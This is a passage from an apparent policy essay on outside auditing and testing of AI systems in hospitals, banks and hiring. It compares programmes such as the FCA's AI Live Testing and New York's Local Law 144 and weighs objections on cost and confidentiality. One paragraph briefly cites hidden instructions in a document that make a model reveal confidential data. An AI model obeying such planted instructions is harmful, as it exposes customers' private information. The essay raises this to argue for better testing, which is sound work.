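Hospitals need evidence about more ordinary failures, such as missed diagnoses. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed laboratories that would test vendors' products on records from several health systems and report the results. A small hospital with 30 sepsis patients a year could then consult results from thousands of patients, including some at similar hospitals. The paper's authors included officials from the FDA and ONC.

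In October 2024 the Coalition for Health AI described a draft programme to certify laboratories that test AI. It would have required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Such conflicts were a concern because the institutions with the most patient records and expertise are often large medical centres that build AI themselves or work with companies that do. Some Republican members of Congress worried that established organisations would judge their competitors' products.

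The federal health department distanced itself from the coalition in 2025, and the coalition has since focused more on guidance for hospitals, some of it written with the Joint Commission. No federal rule requires vendors to submit their products to a laboratory for testing, so vendors whose products have the most serious flaws can avoid it. Some legal publishers have likewise stayed out of Vals AI's comparisons.

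None of these programmes supplies all five of the things that outsiders can add:

| Programme | Own pass mark | Deeper access | Comparison across organisations | Publication | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA AI Live Testing | No; the FCA reviews the firm's measures | Design, test plans and some live results | Yes, among 14 firms | Evaluation due in early 2027 | The FCA can end participation, and has wider powers over firms it authorises |
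| Local Law 144 | Fixed formula, no pass mark | Selection rates by group | Possible where employers post audits | Summary on the employer's website | Fines for a missing audit, but not for a poor ratio |
| Proposed frontier AI audits | Yes | Records, systems and staff, rising with each level | Yes | Summaries of conclusions | None, unless a law or customer adds it |
| Proposed health AI laboratories | Common measures | The product, on several hospitals' records | Yes | Reports for buyers | None |
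| US government pre-release testing | Its own tests, no public pass mark | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Yes | Some results | None under the voluntary agreements |

### Relying on a test of the general model

A bank or hospital mostly can't rely on a developer's audit or a government test of a model instead of testing a product built on that model. As Towers explains, the FCA looks at the whole AI system instead of the model alone, because the risks and benefits depend on how it is used. The system includes the controls on inputs and outputs, the people who supervise it and the setting in which they work.

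Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries. The model may do well on medical exam questions but omit a change in medication because the hospital's software sent it only the last three days of notes. A test of the model alone would miss this fault, as would CAISI's tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Errors can also accumulate when an AI agent carries out several steps. If an agent gets each of four steps right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 92 per cent of the time. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation similarly said that firms test models in a single setting but increasingly link them together in use.

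Bad results from a general test of a model are more likely than good ones to hold for a company's own system. If auditors find that hidden instructions in a document can make a model reveal confidential data, a bank that feeds the same model customers' documents should assume its system has the same weakness until its own tests show otherwise. But if the auditors find no such weakness, the bank's software may still introduce one. The bank also has to know that it is using the version the auditors tested, with similar settings.

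A sensible division of the work would have outside auditors check what a deployer can't see, such as the developer's security, training data and procedures for releasing updates. The bank or hospital would then test its system on its own cases. This second step is needed even after a careful test of the finished product, since four health systems needed very different thresholds for the same Epic sepsis model to catch the same share of cases.

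Deployers are often responsible for AI systems they lack information about. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose their algorithms, known biases or margins of error, and that some firms use only in-house models as a result. The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, so it cannot question the developer of a chatbot that customers consult directly in the way it can question a bank about an assistant. EconoTimes reports that only 40 per cent of the 5,026 consumers in an FCA survey knew they would have no formal route to redress after investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

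### Objections and replies

Outside testing can begin before there are agreed standards for every use, though critics often say it must wait. Respondents to the FCA asked whether 90 per cent accuracy is enough or a system needs 95, and whether it should match a human or do much better. No single figure would suit both a fraud alert and a mortgage decision, but a regulator can agree on measures for one use at a time, as AI Live Testing tries to do. It can also start with failures that are easy to define, such as invented citations. Local Law 144 had an exact formula from the start, and its main problems had other causes.

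Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations. Respondents mentioned the computing needed to run tests and the difficulty of making them repeatable. Sharing a test can reduce the cost. If a thorough test of a sepsis alert cost $300,000 and 200 hospitals used the alert, each hospital's share would be $1,500. Each would still need some local testing, which could focus on its own thresholds and patients. Sharing works less well for a credit model that only one bank uses, so outside testers would do better to focus on the models that affect the most people.

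Confidentiality justifies limiting who sees the raw material, but not excluding all outsiders. The FCA lets Advai's staff see firms' confidential information under controlled conditions, and the monitor at Upstart published its method while withholding commercial secrets. Still, the public can't check results it never sees. Without revealing a patient's record or the code of a credit model, an auditor could at least publish which version it tested, what it measured, the pass mark and whether the system met it.

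Few people can do this work well, and the FCA's pilot has had only 15 places for a whole industry. More audits could mean more weak ones. This is a reason to use experts where they are most useful, for example in a team at the regulator that reruns a random sample of companies' tests, like the backchecks in Gujarat. The team would also gain experience with each case.

The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can reassure people without checking much. An employer in New York can truthfully advertise an independent bias audit even if the audit found poor ratios. A bank can truthfully say it tested its assistant with the FCA. Many customers would take this as approval, although the FCA's terms rule out certification. Stating the scope in the small print won't prevent this misunderstanding. A regulator could require any company that advertises an audit or supervised test to state the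 result next to the claim, and to withdraw the claim after substantially changing the system.
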